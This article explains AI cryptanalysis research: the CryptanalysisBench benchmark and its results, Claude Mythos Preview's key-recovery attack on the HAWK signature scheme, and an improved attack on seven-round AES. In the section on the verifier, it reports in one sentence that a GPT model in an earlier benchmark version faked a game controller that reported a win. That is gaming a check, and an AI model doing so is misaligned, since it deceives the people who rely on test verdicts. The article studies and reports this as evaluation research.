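Running an attack on a cipher is often enough to show whether it works, while checking an answer to an open Erdős problem takes a referee or a proof in Lean. Fluri and colleagues used this advantage to build CryptanalysisBench, which they released in July 2026. Three of its eight authors work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models in the main evaluation.

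The five models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes that cryptographers already knew how to break. They did much worse on schemes with no known practical attack. Most of their successes against the full-strength versions exploited bugs in the supplied code, and only two exposed a flaw in a scheme's design.

### The schemes

NIST chooses many of its standards through open competitions. Cryptographers submit candidates and try to break one another's schemes, and NIST drops some candidates in each round. Fluri and colleagues drew 183 of their 191 tasks from four of these competitions. They left out every winner except AES.

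| Source | Schemes |
|---|---|
| AES competition, 1997–2000 | 15 block ciphers |
| SHA-3 competition, 2008–2012 | 50 hash functions |
| Lightweight Cryptography competition, 2019–2023 | 55 authenticated ciphers |
| Post-quantum process, from 2016 | 63 public-key schemes |
| Elsewhere | 8 ciphers and signature schemes |

The schemes belong to six families: block ciphers, hash functions, authenticated ciphers, and three public-key families, which are signatures, public-key encryption, and key-encapsulation mechanisms. A hash function condenses a message into a short fingerprint, and it fails if an attacker can find two messages with the same fingerprint. An authenticated cipher encrypts a message and adds a tag that reveals tampering. A key-encapsulation mechanism delivers a fresh symmetric key to the owner of a public key.

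Tier 1 consists of 49 schemes with published practical attacks. NIST eliminated nearly all of them in the first two rounds of a competition. Among the NIST entries, only SIKE got further, reaching the fourth round of the post-quantum process before cryptographers broke it.

Tier 2 has the other 142 schemes. Fluri and colleagues found no practical attack on them in the literature, except for four whose known attacks were too slow for Tier 1. Models attack each scheme at full strength and in three weakened versions, which are meant to take about 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60, and 2^60 to 2^80 operations to break. If each of the test machine's eight processor cores performed 10^9 simple operations a second, together they would complete about 2^46 in two hours, so breaking the hardest versions should require a much better attack than the test's designers had in mind.

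A third group, the challenge set, covers AES and six other well-studied ciphers, including the widely used ChaCha. Each is reduced to the most rounds that the best known theoretical attack can reach, provided that the attack takes more than 2^60 operations. AES is tested with seven of its 10 rounds and ChaCha with seven of its 20. To succeed, a model would have to find a practical attack where only a theoretical one is known. Fluri and colleagues report that this set is far from solved but give no separate score for it.

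### One task from prompt to verdict

One example task uses FEAL-4, a four-round cipher that engineers at the Japanese company NTT designed in 1987. The prompt describes the exercise as academic research, lists the tools and sets the time limit. It also states that an efficient attack exists, although nobody knows whether that is true for most Tier 2 schemes.

The model gets the cipher's source code and a Linux environment where it can write and run programs. It may use the internet to install software but not to look up the scheme or attacks on it. The challenger, which holds the secret key and runs the security game, is in a separate environment.

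OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrote FEAL-4 as input for Z3, a general-purpose solver that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints, with the bits of the key as the unknowns. Each chosen plaintext and its ciphertext added constraints, and a few dozen of these pairs were enough for Z3 to find the key.

A model must submit two files, one naming a game and the other containing a script that wins it without further help. The verifier starts a new game with a new secret and gives the script up to two hours. In a key-recovery game, the script wins only if its key correctly decrypts a set of test ciphertexts.

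No person or language model has to judge whether the attack worked. But the verifier can still be fooled. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model set up a fake game controller that reported a win, and the verifier accepted it. The verdict also doesn't distinguish a flaw in the design from a bug in the code, so Fluri and colleagues had to classify the wins afterwards by reading the models' transcripts.

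### Results on schemes with published attacks

Each model had two attempts at every task, with two hours to develop each attack, and a success in either attempt counted.

| Schemes broken | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy version | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium version | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
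| Tier 2, hard version | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Fluri and colleagues also plot performance against running time, tokens and cost, but they do not state the evaluation's total cost. Mythos 5 clearly outperforms the other models only when it has enough computation.

All five models solved the same 24 tasks in Tier 1, usually by finding a weakness visible in the source code. Some authenticated ciphers, for example, compute a tag that does not depend on the message's length. Two different messages can then have the same tag, so an attacker can ask for the tag of one and attach it to the other. In the hash function Khichidi-1, the internal value passed from one block to the next collapses to 32 bits. An attacker would need to try only about 80,000 random messages for an even chance that two of them produce the same internal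 value.

About 78 per cent of each model's Tier 1 successes exploited weaknesses in a scheme's design. The rest relied on implementation bugs, such as an indexing error that leaves part of the message out of the fingerprint. Fluri and colleagues kept these bugs because correcting every submission would have been too much work and would have produced code that nobody had proposed.

Models usually failed because they identified the right weakness but could not turn it into a finished attack. They often gave the problem to a general solver that ran out of time, or attempted full key recovery when a forgery would have been enough. When Mythos 5 had 16 hours instead of two, its Tier 1 score rose from 42 schemes to 47. It broke SIKE after 8.9 hours, using an attack that two mathematicians had published in 2023.

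Anthropic's models improved quickly on the same 49 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nine, Sonnet 4.6 solved 34, and Sonnet 5 solved 37. Sonnet 4.5 could often name the intended attack but could not write working code for it. Much of the gain may therefore come from better programming and persistence rather than better mathematical ideas.

### Remembering an attack or deriving it

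Every Tier 1 attack was public before the test, and most were old enough to appear in the models' training data. Fluri and colleagues searched the logs for attempts by the models to look up the attacks online and found none. This rules out online lookup, but the models could still have reproduced attacks from their training data.

The transcripts show that the models differed in what they mentioned. RVB, a proposal for exchanging keys, hides a secret whole number *r*. An attacker knows cos θ and cos *r*θ, and taking inverse cosines gives

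*r*θ = ± arccos(cos *r*θ) + 2π*k*

for some unknown whole number *k*. Lattice reduction, a standard method for finding small whole numbers that satisfy such relations, then recovers *r*. Mythos 5 named the published family of attacks. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 cited nothing and worked from the cosine identity. That does not prove that they derived the attack independently.

The prompt also tells models not to recall a solution they might have seen in training. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction could inflate their count of rediscoveries.

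CryptanalysisBench also left the Tier 1 schemes in their original form, which made them easy to recognise. The code for one, RLCE-KEM, included a tool by the scheme's designer that prints a warning about the attack that breaks the scheme. Changing the names and constants would have made the schemes harder to recognise, although a model might still have recognised their structure.

In a separate experiment, Fluri and colleagues gave three Claude models a description of the known attack on each scheme. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 successes to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. Fluri and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is carrying out an attack rather than knowing it. That fits the results when models were given more time, but the small gains for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 could also mean that those models had already memorized many of the attacks. On nearly half of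 the tasks they solved, the models did not open the description. In one case, Sonnet 5 called it a leaked solution and did not use it.

Reading the paper could also make a model do worse. On the signature scheme pqsigRM, Sonnet 5 originally forged a signature in seconds from the public verification equation. When it had the paper, it attempted the published key recovery, which needs about 4,000 queries, and did not finish.

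The best evidence that models derived attacks rather than recalling them comes from AIMer, whose published attack appeared after the models' training data ended. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 both recovered the secret by combining pairs of equations so that the secret cancelled out, a step the published attack does not use. In an easier version of the task, Opus 4.7 remembered textbook estimates of the computation needed to attack a related scheme and so gave up on an approach that worked for Opus 4.8. But one scheme is not enough to determine how much of the Tier 1 score comes from recall.

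### Schemes without a known practical attack

Published solutions are less of a concern in Tier 2. Mythos 5 broke 61 of the tier's 142 schemes in at least one version, followed by Opus 4.8 with 37, GPT-5.5 with 31, Sonnet 5 with 29 and GLM-5.2 with 24. These totals include many breaks of deliberately weakened schemes.

Together, the five models broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten had bugs in the supplied code that contradicted a clear specification. In EMBLEM, for instance, a faulty routine fills part of the public key with zeros. Two more, LIMA and DAGS, had specifications that left out a necessary precaution, so a programmer could follow them exactly and still produce an insecure system. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the designs themselves.

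The models did more cryptanalysis on the weakened versions, mostly with textbook methods. Mythos 5 found genuine attacks on 38 of the easy versions, compared with 21 for Opus 4.8 and between 13 and 17 for each of the other models. On the hard versions, Mythos 5 found about eight and the others roughly one each. These attacks depend on the reduced parameters, and Fluri and colleagues do not expect them to work on the full schemes.

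Weakening the schemes also introduced some accidental flaws. Fluri and colleagues used the usual reduced versions of AES and ChaCha, but Opus 4.8 proposed the changes for most other schemes. In one case, shortening a loop in the hash function Twister made it ignore the later parts of each message. Each model had eight or nine wins that relied on such flaws. These wins are not evidence about the original schemes, and Fluri and colleagues counted them separately from genuine attacks in their analysis.

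More time helped here too. With 16 hours, Mythos 5 broke some version of 75 schemes, up from 61, and broke 21 at full strength, up from 12. Most of the additional full-strength breaks again exploited faulty code. Mythos 5 solved 57 tasks that it had failed in the shorter runs, but it had already found the weakness in about 49 of them during those runs. It also failed 12 tasks that it had solved before, which Fluri and colleagues attribute to chance.

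### The attacks on SpoC and KINDI

SpoC is an authenticated cipher from NIST's lightweight cryptography competition. It loads a secret key and a nonce (a number meant to be used only once) into an internal state, then scrambles the state with a permutation, a reversible operation that contains no secret. Anyone who learns the whole state can run the permutation backwards, so part of the state must stay hidden.

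The 128-bit version skips an initial scrambling step when there is no message and no associated data (information that the cipher authenticates but does not encrypt). An attacker chooses the nonces and requests two encryptions, one of an empty message and one of a single block. The attacker can combine the outputs to recover the full state after one application of the permutation, then reverse the permutation to get the starting state, which contains the key.

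Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found this attack, using the same two queries. It recovers the full 128-bit key from the unmodified scheme. Fluri and colleagues do not say whether both queries use the same nonce. If they do, the attack breaks the usual rule against reusing a nonce, so it would matter less to users who follow that rule.

KINDI is a key-encapsulation mechanism from the post-quantum process. Such mechanisms must resist attackers who alter a ciphertext and observe how the receiver reacts. The standard protection is the Fujisaki–Okamoto transformation, which makes the receiver re-encrypt the decrypted message and compare the result with the received ciphertext, so that any alteration shows up as a mismatch.

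KINDI's designers left out this comparison to save time, citing a lemma that only one ciphertext can decrypt to any given encapsulated key. The lemma is false because slightly altered ciphertexts can produce the same key. Mythos 5 used this mistake to build an attack. The attacker repeatedly alters ciphertexts and observes whether the result changes. Because this depends on the receiver's secret key, the attacker eventually gathers enough information to recover that key.

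Both attacks run, so there is little doubt that they work against the supplied schemes. The evidence that they are new is weaker because it rests on Fluri and colleagues' own search, though the group includes experienced cryptanalysts. They describe both attacks as previously unreported "to the best of our knowledge". For SpoC, they cite three earlier analyses, which either applied only to versions with fewer steps or needed large amounts of data to attack the smaller 64-bit variant. For KINDI, they say they know of no earlier publication of the flaw.

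The Erdős problems showed how easily a search for earlier reports can miss one. Some attacks on early NIST candidates appeared only in public comment threads, where they could be hard to find. Fluri and colleagues reasonably interpret the identical queries against SpoC as evidence of a real flaw in the design. The queries are not evidence that the attack is new, because two models could have learned the same idea from similar training data.

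If nobody found the flaws earlier, the findings are new results obtained with familiar methods. Cryptographers already knew that unusual inputs such as empty messages need careful handling and that omitting the Fujisaki–Okamoto check is risky. NIST had also dropped both schemes years before, so specialists had little reason to keep examining them. The findings are still useful because a designer could have run the same test before submitting either scheme.

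### The benchmarks of 2025

Tests from the previous year required much less. For *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) encrypted 262 short texts with nine simple ciphers, making 2,358 problems. A model was given three texts with their encrypted forms and had to decrypt a fourth exactly. One of the ciphers, ROT13, moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning "Peter" into "Crgre".

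The best of the 18 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 45.14 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored 40.59 per cent, and several models scored below 1 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted 83 per cent of the ROT13 texts but only about 2 per cent of those encrypted with the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount taken from a repeating keyword. No model exceeded 7.25 per cent on Vigenère, which people have known how to break since the 19th century.

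To solve these problems, a model has to infer a simple rule from examples and apply it to every character without error. A cryptanalyst attacking a modern scheme usually knows the rule, since the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. The cryptanalyst has to find a weakness that works for any key and turn it into an efficient program. Decrypting one text does not require finding such a weakness, and a model that understands the rule can still fail on a long string of letters.

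*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) also tested decryption. According to Fluri and colleagues, its tests included texts encrypted with toy ciphers and with modern algorithms such as AES and RSA. Nobody has a practical way to decrypt properly implemented AES without the key, so a model's failure on an AES text would be weak evidence of its skill level.

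*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real attacks. It used 135 multiple-choice questions, 30 proof problems and 150 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises that hide a message behind a deliberately flawed system. Each part was worth 100 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 17 models, with 234.8 points against 267.0 for human experts. The best models beat the experts on the multiple-choice questions, where o3 made only three mistakes, but were far behind on the capture-the-flag challenges.

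One of those challenges encrypts the same message *m* twice with RSA, using the same modulus *n* but different exponents, 71 and 101. The attacker sees *c*₁ = *m*^71 and *c*₂ = *m*^101, both modulo *n* (as remainders after division by *n*). Because 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1, dividing *c*₁^37 by *c*₂^26 modulo *n* gives *m* without factoring *n*. Writing the program takes some skill, but the challenge's author planted the flaw and the method is standard. CryptanalysisBench instead uses schemes that their designers meant to be secure, and those in Tier 2 may have no practical attack.

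The 2025 and 2026 scores do not form a single trend, because models answered CipherBank's prompts directly, while on the newer benchmark they have hours of computing time and a programming environment. The Claude models' results on the same 49 Tier 1 tasks are better evidence of progress.

### Anthropic's role and the choice of targets

Automatic checks of whether each script wins the game limit how far Anthropic's involvement could bias the scores. The choice of models is more of a problem. Fluri and colleagues could test Mythos 5 through their collaboration with Anthropic, but not GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked the tasks. Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5 therefore does not show how Anthropic's best model compared with OpenAI's best at the time. Researchers, including some from Anthropic, also had to judge which wins were genuine cryptanalysis. Every model used the same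 scaffold, and Sonnet 5 in particular often lost because it did not finish the required files.

The choice of targets matters more to anyone worried about deployed systems, because schemes that lost competitions are weaker on average than standards. A model that breaks 86 per cent of schemes chosen because practical attacks already existed could not necessarily break 86 per cent of the cryptography in use. The benchmark is better suited to finding simple mistakes in new proposals, as the SpoC and KINDI attacks show.

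The benchmark also misses some kinds of progress, because only attacks that run within the time limit count. Anthropic made an attack on seven-round AES several hundred times faster, for example, but it would score nothing because it is still far too slow to run. Anthropic describes finding this attack and the one on HAWK in projects separate from the benchmark, with their own scaffolds and much longer runs, although Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that the company found both by using the benchmark. HAWK is not among the benchmark's 191 tasks.

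## The attack on the HAWK signature scheme

SpoC and KINDI had been out of NIST's competitions for years when language models found their flaws, but HAWK was still a candidate. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK was one of nine post-quantum signature schemes still in contention. Eleven weeks later, HAWK's designers withdrew it because Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, had found a much faster way to recover its private keys.

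HAWK dates from 2022 and was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine. It offered fast signing, compact keys and short signatures. According to *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026), signatures are 555 bytes in HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, and 1,221 bytes in HAWK-1024. The designers also published HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version, as a practice target for cryptanalysts.

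### HAWK's public and private keys

HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find how to turn one description of a lattice into another description of the same lattice.

The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates, because every grid point is a sum of whole multiples of them. The arrows *b*₁ = (2, 1) and *b*₂ = (1, 1) describe the same grid, since (1, 0) = *b*₁ − *b*₂ and (0, 1) = 2*b*₂ − *b*₁.

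Suppose someone keeps the coordinates of *b*₁ and *b*₂ secret and publishes only their dot products, *b*₁·*b*₁ = 5, *b*₁·*b*₂ = 3 and *b*₂·*b*₂ = 2. These three numbers fix the lengths of the arrows and the angle between them. An attacker has to find coordinates that give these dot products. This is easy in the plane because the only way to write 5 as a sum of two squares is 4 + 1, so *b*₁ must be (2, 1) or one of its mirror images.

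A HAWK private key is a skewed description of this kind, and the public key is its table of products. HAWK-512 uses a grid in 1,024 dimensions, where nobody knows a fast way to recover the coordinates. The full description would have about a million entries, but HAWK uses the extra algebraic symmetry of a structured lattice to compress it into four polynomials with 512 coefficients each.

To sign a message, the owner of the private key converts the message into a target and finds a lattice point near it. This is easy for the owner, who can use the key to work in the ordinary grid. Anyone can use the public products to measure the distance and so check the signature, but the products give no easy way to find a nearby point.

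### How a symmetry helps an attacker

An automorphism of a lattice is a rotation or reflection that moves every lattice point onto a lattice point. The square grid has eight automorphisms that keep the origin in place. Four are rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and four are reflections.

The reflection that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, −*y*) takes *b*₁ to (2, −1), which is 3*b*₁ − 4*b*₂, and *b*₂ to (1, −1), which is 2*b*₁ − 3*b*₂. An attacker who learned these two formulas could use them without knowing any coordinates. The reflection turns *mb*₁ + *nb*₂ into (3*m* + 2*n*)*b*₁ − (4*m* + 3*n*)*b*₂, which is the original point only if *n* = −*m*, so it fixes only the multiples of *b*₁ − *b*₂. From the published products, the squared length of *b*₁ − *b*₂ is 5 − 6 + 2 = 1, so it is one of the grid's original unit arrows. The reflection reverses the multiples of *b*₁ − 2*b*₂, which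 gives the other unit arrow. With both arrows, the attacker has the private key after two searches along a line instead of one search in the plane.

Some symmetries don't help the attacker. For example, every lattice has a symmetry that sends each point to its opposite, but it leaves only the origin in place, so it doesn't give them a smaller lattice to search.

In *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that knowing a nontrivial automorphism, or symmetry, of HAWK's lattice would halve the scheme's bits of security, because an attacker could then search a lattice with at most half as many dimensions. The automorphisms they called trivial were those that attackers could already compute from the public key, including one that other cryptographers had discovered in 2024.

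They did not know how to find one. They took their theorem as evidence that finding one is hard, since otherwise HAWK's underlying problem would be easier than cryptographers believed, but they added that it might be. Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, presented the work at NIST's conference that September (Pulles, 2025).

### The attack in three steps

Mythos Preview found a way to compute such a symmetry from the public key. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, a technical paper by Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis (2026), contains the proof.

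HAWK's polynomials use a symbol ζ whose *n*th power is −1, where *n* is 256, 512 or 1,024 depending on the version. Replacing ζ with −ζ, an operation written here as τ, reverses the sign of every odd power, so 3 + 2ζ + 5ζ² becomes 3 − 2ζ + 5ζ². On the ordinary grid, τ reverses the sign of half the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, like the reflection in the plane.

Clearly, τ is a symmetry of the ordinary grid, but the attacker needs to express it in terms of the public description, as with the formulas for *b*₁ and *b*₂ above, and doing so appears to require the private key. If *B* is the private key, written as a two-by-two table of polynomials, the translated symmetry sends a point *x* to *V*τ(*x*), where *V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*).

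The first step of the attack narrows down *V* without using *B*. Applying τ twice changes nothing, so *V* multiplied by τ(*V*) gives the identity matrix. A second equation connects *V* to the public key and its image under τ. The attacker can write both as linear equations with known coefficients. Their whole-number solutions form a new lattice with *n* dimensions, half as many as HAWK's own lattice. *V* is one of the shortest vectors in this new lattice. This holds for every HAWK key, however the owner generated it.

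The second step finds the *n* + 2 shortest vectors of the new lattice, which takes nearly all the computation. Of these, only *V* and −*V* differ from the identity matrix by an even number in every entry, so a quick parity check identifies them.

In the third step, the attacker uses *V* the same way as in the plane. The points that the symmetry leaves in place form another *n*-dimensional lattice, which is an ordinary grid in disguise. One more search recovers its unit vectors, and two suitable ones make up a working private key. This key may differ from the owner's, but its signatures are valid under the owner's public key.

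The attack depends on HAWK's public key being a table of products and its private matrix having determinant 1. It does not apply to Falcon, a related lattice scheme that NIST is standardising and that relies on a different hard problem.

### From 2^64 to 2^38

The usual attacks on lattices repeatedly search for the shortest vector in a smaller block of dimensions. The work for each search grows roughly as 2^(0.292*d*), where *d* is the block size, so halving *d* halves the exponent.

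Anthropic reports that the attack reduces the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. Anthropic also says the attack halves HAWK's key strength, meaning the number of bits rather than the amount of work.

The new figure is 38 rather than 32, which would be half of 64, because the block size does not quite halve at this key size. HAWK's designers estimated that the best earlier attack needed blocks of 211 dimensions, and the new one needs 129, or 61 per cent as many. For HAWK-1024 the ratio is 55 per cent, and it approaches one half as keys grow.

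The starting figure is also uncertain by a couple of bits. Straznickas and Weis list 2^62 for the old attack on HAWK-256, which would make the improvement a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million. These figures cover a single search and leave out constant factors. When they count elementary logic operations, one search falls from 2^74 operations to 2^52.

The second scale is closer to what a computer does. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At 10^9 simple operations per core per second, that is about 2^50 operations. If the attack took only 2^38 such operations, the same server would finish in about three seconds.

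For the two versions meant for real use, Straznickas and Weis give total costs in elementary operations.

| | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Block size, earlier attack | 452 | 940 |
| Block size, new attack | 257 | 513 |
| Total cost, earlier attack | 2^150 | 2^288 |
| Total cost, new attack, with the proven limit on searches | 2^108 | 2^182 |
| Total cost, new attack, heuristic estimate | about 2^81 | about 2^147 |

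The exponents of 2^108 and 2^182 in the table are well above half the old exponents because the proof has to allow for millions of searches. In practice, an attacker would probably need far fewer. The heuristic estimate, which follows the methods of HAWK's designers, gives exponents close to half the old ones.

Even so, nobody can recover a HAWK-512 key. A machine performing 10^12 operations a second would need about ten trillion years for 2^108 operations, or about 67,000 years on the heuristic estimate. Neither figure accounts for the enormous memory that the search requires. Running time grows steeply even at small sizes. With 128 coefficients in each polynomial, the attack took 8.6 minutes on one core. HAWK-256 has twice as many coefficients and takes about 2,500 times as much processor time.

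### Evidence that the attack works

Straznickas and Weis generated two HAWK-256 public keys with the designers' software and recovered a working private key for each, with no failed attempts. They released the program, which finishes by signing a message with the recovered key and checking the signature with the official HAWK code. Anyone with a suitable server can repeat the test on a new key.

The program uses some shortcuts that the researchers have not proved will always work, so a successful run does not confirm every step of the theorem. A separate script checks the main lemmas exactly on small examples. The researchers did not attempt HAWK-512, so their estimates for larger keys still depend on the proof and on a model of how much computation each search needs.

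Members of the HAWK team reviewed the paper before publication. It is still a preprint, but specialists have accepted the result. *Beyond LWE* (2026), an October survey of alternative foundations for post-quantum cryptography, reports the same estimates of the computation the attack needs, along with the recovery of a HAWK-256 key. The attack on seven-round AES was much harder to check because nobody can run it.

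### The agents and their operator

Anthropic ran several copies of Mythos Preview as agents in an isolated computing environment. The agents could exchange messages, run Python and the mathematics software Sage, and read published cryptography. They began with a long review of the literature, then worked through the mathematics and tested ideas on the computer.

Two of the agents looked into the idea that led to the attack. One rejected it as infeasible. The other found a way to make it work, and after more messages they agreed that the attack was sound. A single agent might well have stopped after rejecting the idea. The agents then wrote software to carry out the whole attack. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's commercial prices.

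The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic describes this person's help as project management, such as suggesting how the agents should keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Straznickas and Weis describe the division of labour slightly differently, calling most of the mathematical discoveries "AI-assisted" and saying that the human authors mainly directed, organised and verified the work. They also reviewed and edited text that AI had partly written.

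On the three-level scale that Feng and colleagues used for Aletheia, the HAWK attack probably belongs at the top level, where the core content comes from the AI. But almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company released the model's reasoning from the discovery of the AES attack but lists no equivalent for HAWK, so outsiders cannot see how specific the operator's advice was or when the agents read van Gent and Pulles. Anthropic also does not say how many projects failed, so the average cost of finding such an attack is unknown.

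Straznickas and Weis also thank HAWK's designers for advice on crediting earlier work, which they say AI assistance makes harder. The same problem troubled the mathematicians who checked Aletheia's proofs.

### Known tools and a missed attack

The cryptographer Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, says the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics". He thinks it extends well-known tools and applies them more thoroughly than anyone had before. He finds this worrying because AI systems do this kind of work well.

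The paper's account of earlier work largely supports him. Van Gent and Pulles had shown how to recover a key from a symmetry. Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, had published the method for the main search in 2023. The operation τ is standard in algebraic number theory.

The step between them was new. Straznickas and Weis say that every earlier attack of this type they know of used complex conjugation, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. Using conjugation instead of τ in their construction makes the second equation much weaker, and the resulting lattice has 3*n*/2 dimensions instead of *n*. The attack required trying τ, noticing that the equations became linear, and proving that *V* was among the shortest solutions. Ducas's proof that his method terminates also fails for the new lattice, so the paper contains a replacement. In the terms used for the Erdős results, this is a new answer and a new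 combination of tools, with one new construction, but no new concept comparable to differential cryptanalysis.

Experts missed the attack during two years of public review, but this is less damning than it sounds because they had only about a year to combine the pieces. The theorem of van Gent and Pulles appeared in June 2025, and Anthropic sent HAWK's designers the finished attack in June 2026. Van Gent and Pulles also suspected that the missing piece was hard to find. In its report on the second round, NIST had asked for more study of HAWK's underlying problem, but it had also written that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system.

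Some specialists were close to the same result. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted a paper to a preprint archive on 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* reduces the search to 3*n*/4 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-512 that is 385, compared with 513 for the best earlier proof and 257 for Anthropic's attack. Their lattice has the same shape as the one Straznickas and Weis obtain from complex conjugation. They had found most of the same structure but not the symmetry that halves the problem.

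In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, another group (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an algorithm that would recover keys in polynomial time, which would be a far more serious break. The algorithm relies on four unproven assumptions about numbers.

In its summary of the discussion on NIST's public mailing list, Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells post-quantum security services, says that a researcher there disclosed a second, weaker attack in a draft dated 17 July. The researcher reportedly found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, by a different mathematical route. If so, more than one model could find HAWK's weakness, as could human specialists with a little more time.

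Green is right that the attack uses known methods, but that doesn't make the result minor. Much good cryptanalysis consists of noticing that a known method applies where nobody has tried it. The agents did this on a scheme that experts were actively studying, so the result is better evidence of skill than the attacks on SpoC and KINDI.

### HAWK's withdrawal

Anthropic posted the attack to NIST's mailing list on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum, a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result checked out independently, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the original post. The designers had received the attack weeks earlier, so they had more than those 17 hours to decide.

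The Hacker News reports their reasons. They confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover an equivalent key. The straightforward repairs, doubling the parameters or using matrices larger than two by two, would each have made HAWK uncompetitive. A user who wanted the strength originally claimed for HAWK-512 would have to move to HAWK-1024, whose signatures are more than twice as long. HAWK would then have lost its main advantage because, as one participant on the mailing list had pointed out, a HAWK-1024 public key and signature together are about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, which NIST has already standardised.

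Changing the number system is a less obvious repair. Straznickas and Weis prove that systems based on powers of a single odd prime have no counterpart of τ. The weaker version of the attack, with complex conjugation, would still work there and reduce the block size by an estimated 28 per cent. The redesign would also need new analysis.

Ducas, a professor at Leiden University, responded calmly. He said that the team wanted to explore "a completely new direction in lattice-based cryptography" and that HAWK had succeeded in drawing attention to the idea and getting people to test it seriously (Leiden University, 2026).

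The discussion on the mailing list soon turned to future claims. Qtonic Quantum reports that several participants wanted AI-assisted attacks to come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on smaller versions of the schemes. One called for agreed rules for judging such claims because they feared that claims would otherwise arrive faster than people could check them. The attack on HAWK had already been demonstrated on a smaller version, which is partly why the matter was settled so quickly.

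In early December 2026, NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page still listed HAWK, with a note that its team had withdrawn it. Eight candidates remain, and none is based on lattices. No deployed system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace any software.

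## The attack on seven-round AES

Anybody with a suitable server can test the HAWK attack by running it, but Anthropic's other main result of July 2026, a faster attack on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds, is far too large to run. Nasr and Carlini estimate in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that it takes as much time as about 2^89 encryptions, compared with 2^99 for the 2013 attack it improves on. Neither the new attack nor the 2013 one threatens AES, because both need an impossible amount of data. Claude Mythos Preview found the improvement in about a week, and the two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

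### The meet-in-the-middle method

AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a square. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, moves the bytes to new positions, mixes the four bytes of each column, and combines the result with key material by XOR (written ⊕), which adds bits without carrying. The last round skips the mixing.

An attacker who tries to undo all seven rounds soon has to guess the whole key. In a meet-in-the-middle attack, the attacker guesses only a few key bytes at each end of the cipher and compares the resulting values for the middle rounds with a table computed in advance.

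The table describes four rounds in the middle. Suppose 256 blocks differ only in their first byte, which takes every possible value. After four rounds, the first bytes of the results form a sequence of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 sequences of that length, but in 2008 Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed that at most 2^200 can occur, because 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole sequence. An attacker can list these sequences in the table without knowing the key. The attacker then guesses the outer key bytes, uses them to strip the outer rounds from real ciphertexts, and looks up the resulting sequence. The guess is very probably right if the sequence is in the table, and wrong if it is not.

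A table of 2^200 entries is no use against a 128-bit key. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir replaced the ordered sequence with a count of how often each value occurs, ignoring their order. One of the unknown key bytes affects only the order, so the attacker no longer had to guess it. The three researchers also cut the table to 2^127 entries by limiting it to messages from pairs whose difference spreads through the cipher in a particular pattern. Such pairs are rare, so these attacks need a lot of data to find one.

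Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean improved the method further in 2013. Their attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, the time of 2^99 encryptions, and memory for 2^90 blocks of 16 bytes, and it succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. The attacker gets about 2^72 pairs of messages that might follow the pattern and tries 2^24 combinations of key bytes for each. This means computing 2^96 fingerprints, each of which takes as long as eight encryptions.

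### The Möbius Bridge

One of the key bytes in those 2^24 combinations belongs to the sixth round, and the 2013 attack tries all 256 values for it. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that is the same for every value of this byte. The attacker can skip the guess and work out the byte later, so the number of fingerprints falls from 2^96 to 2^88.

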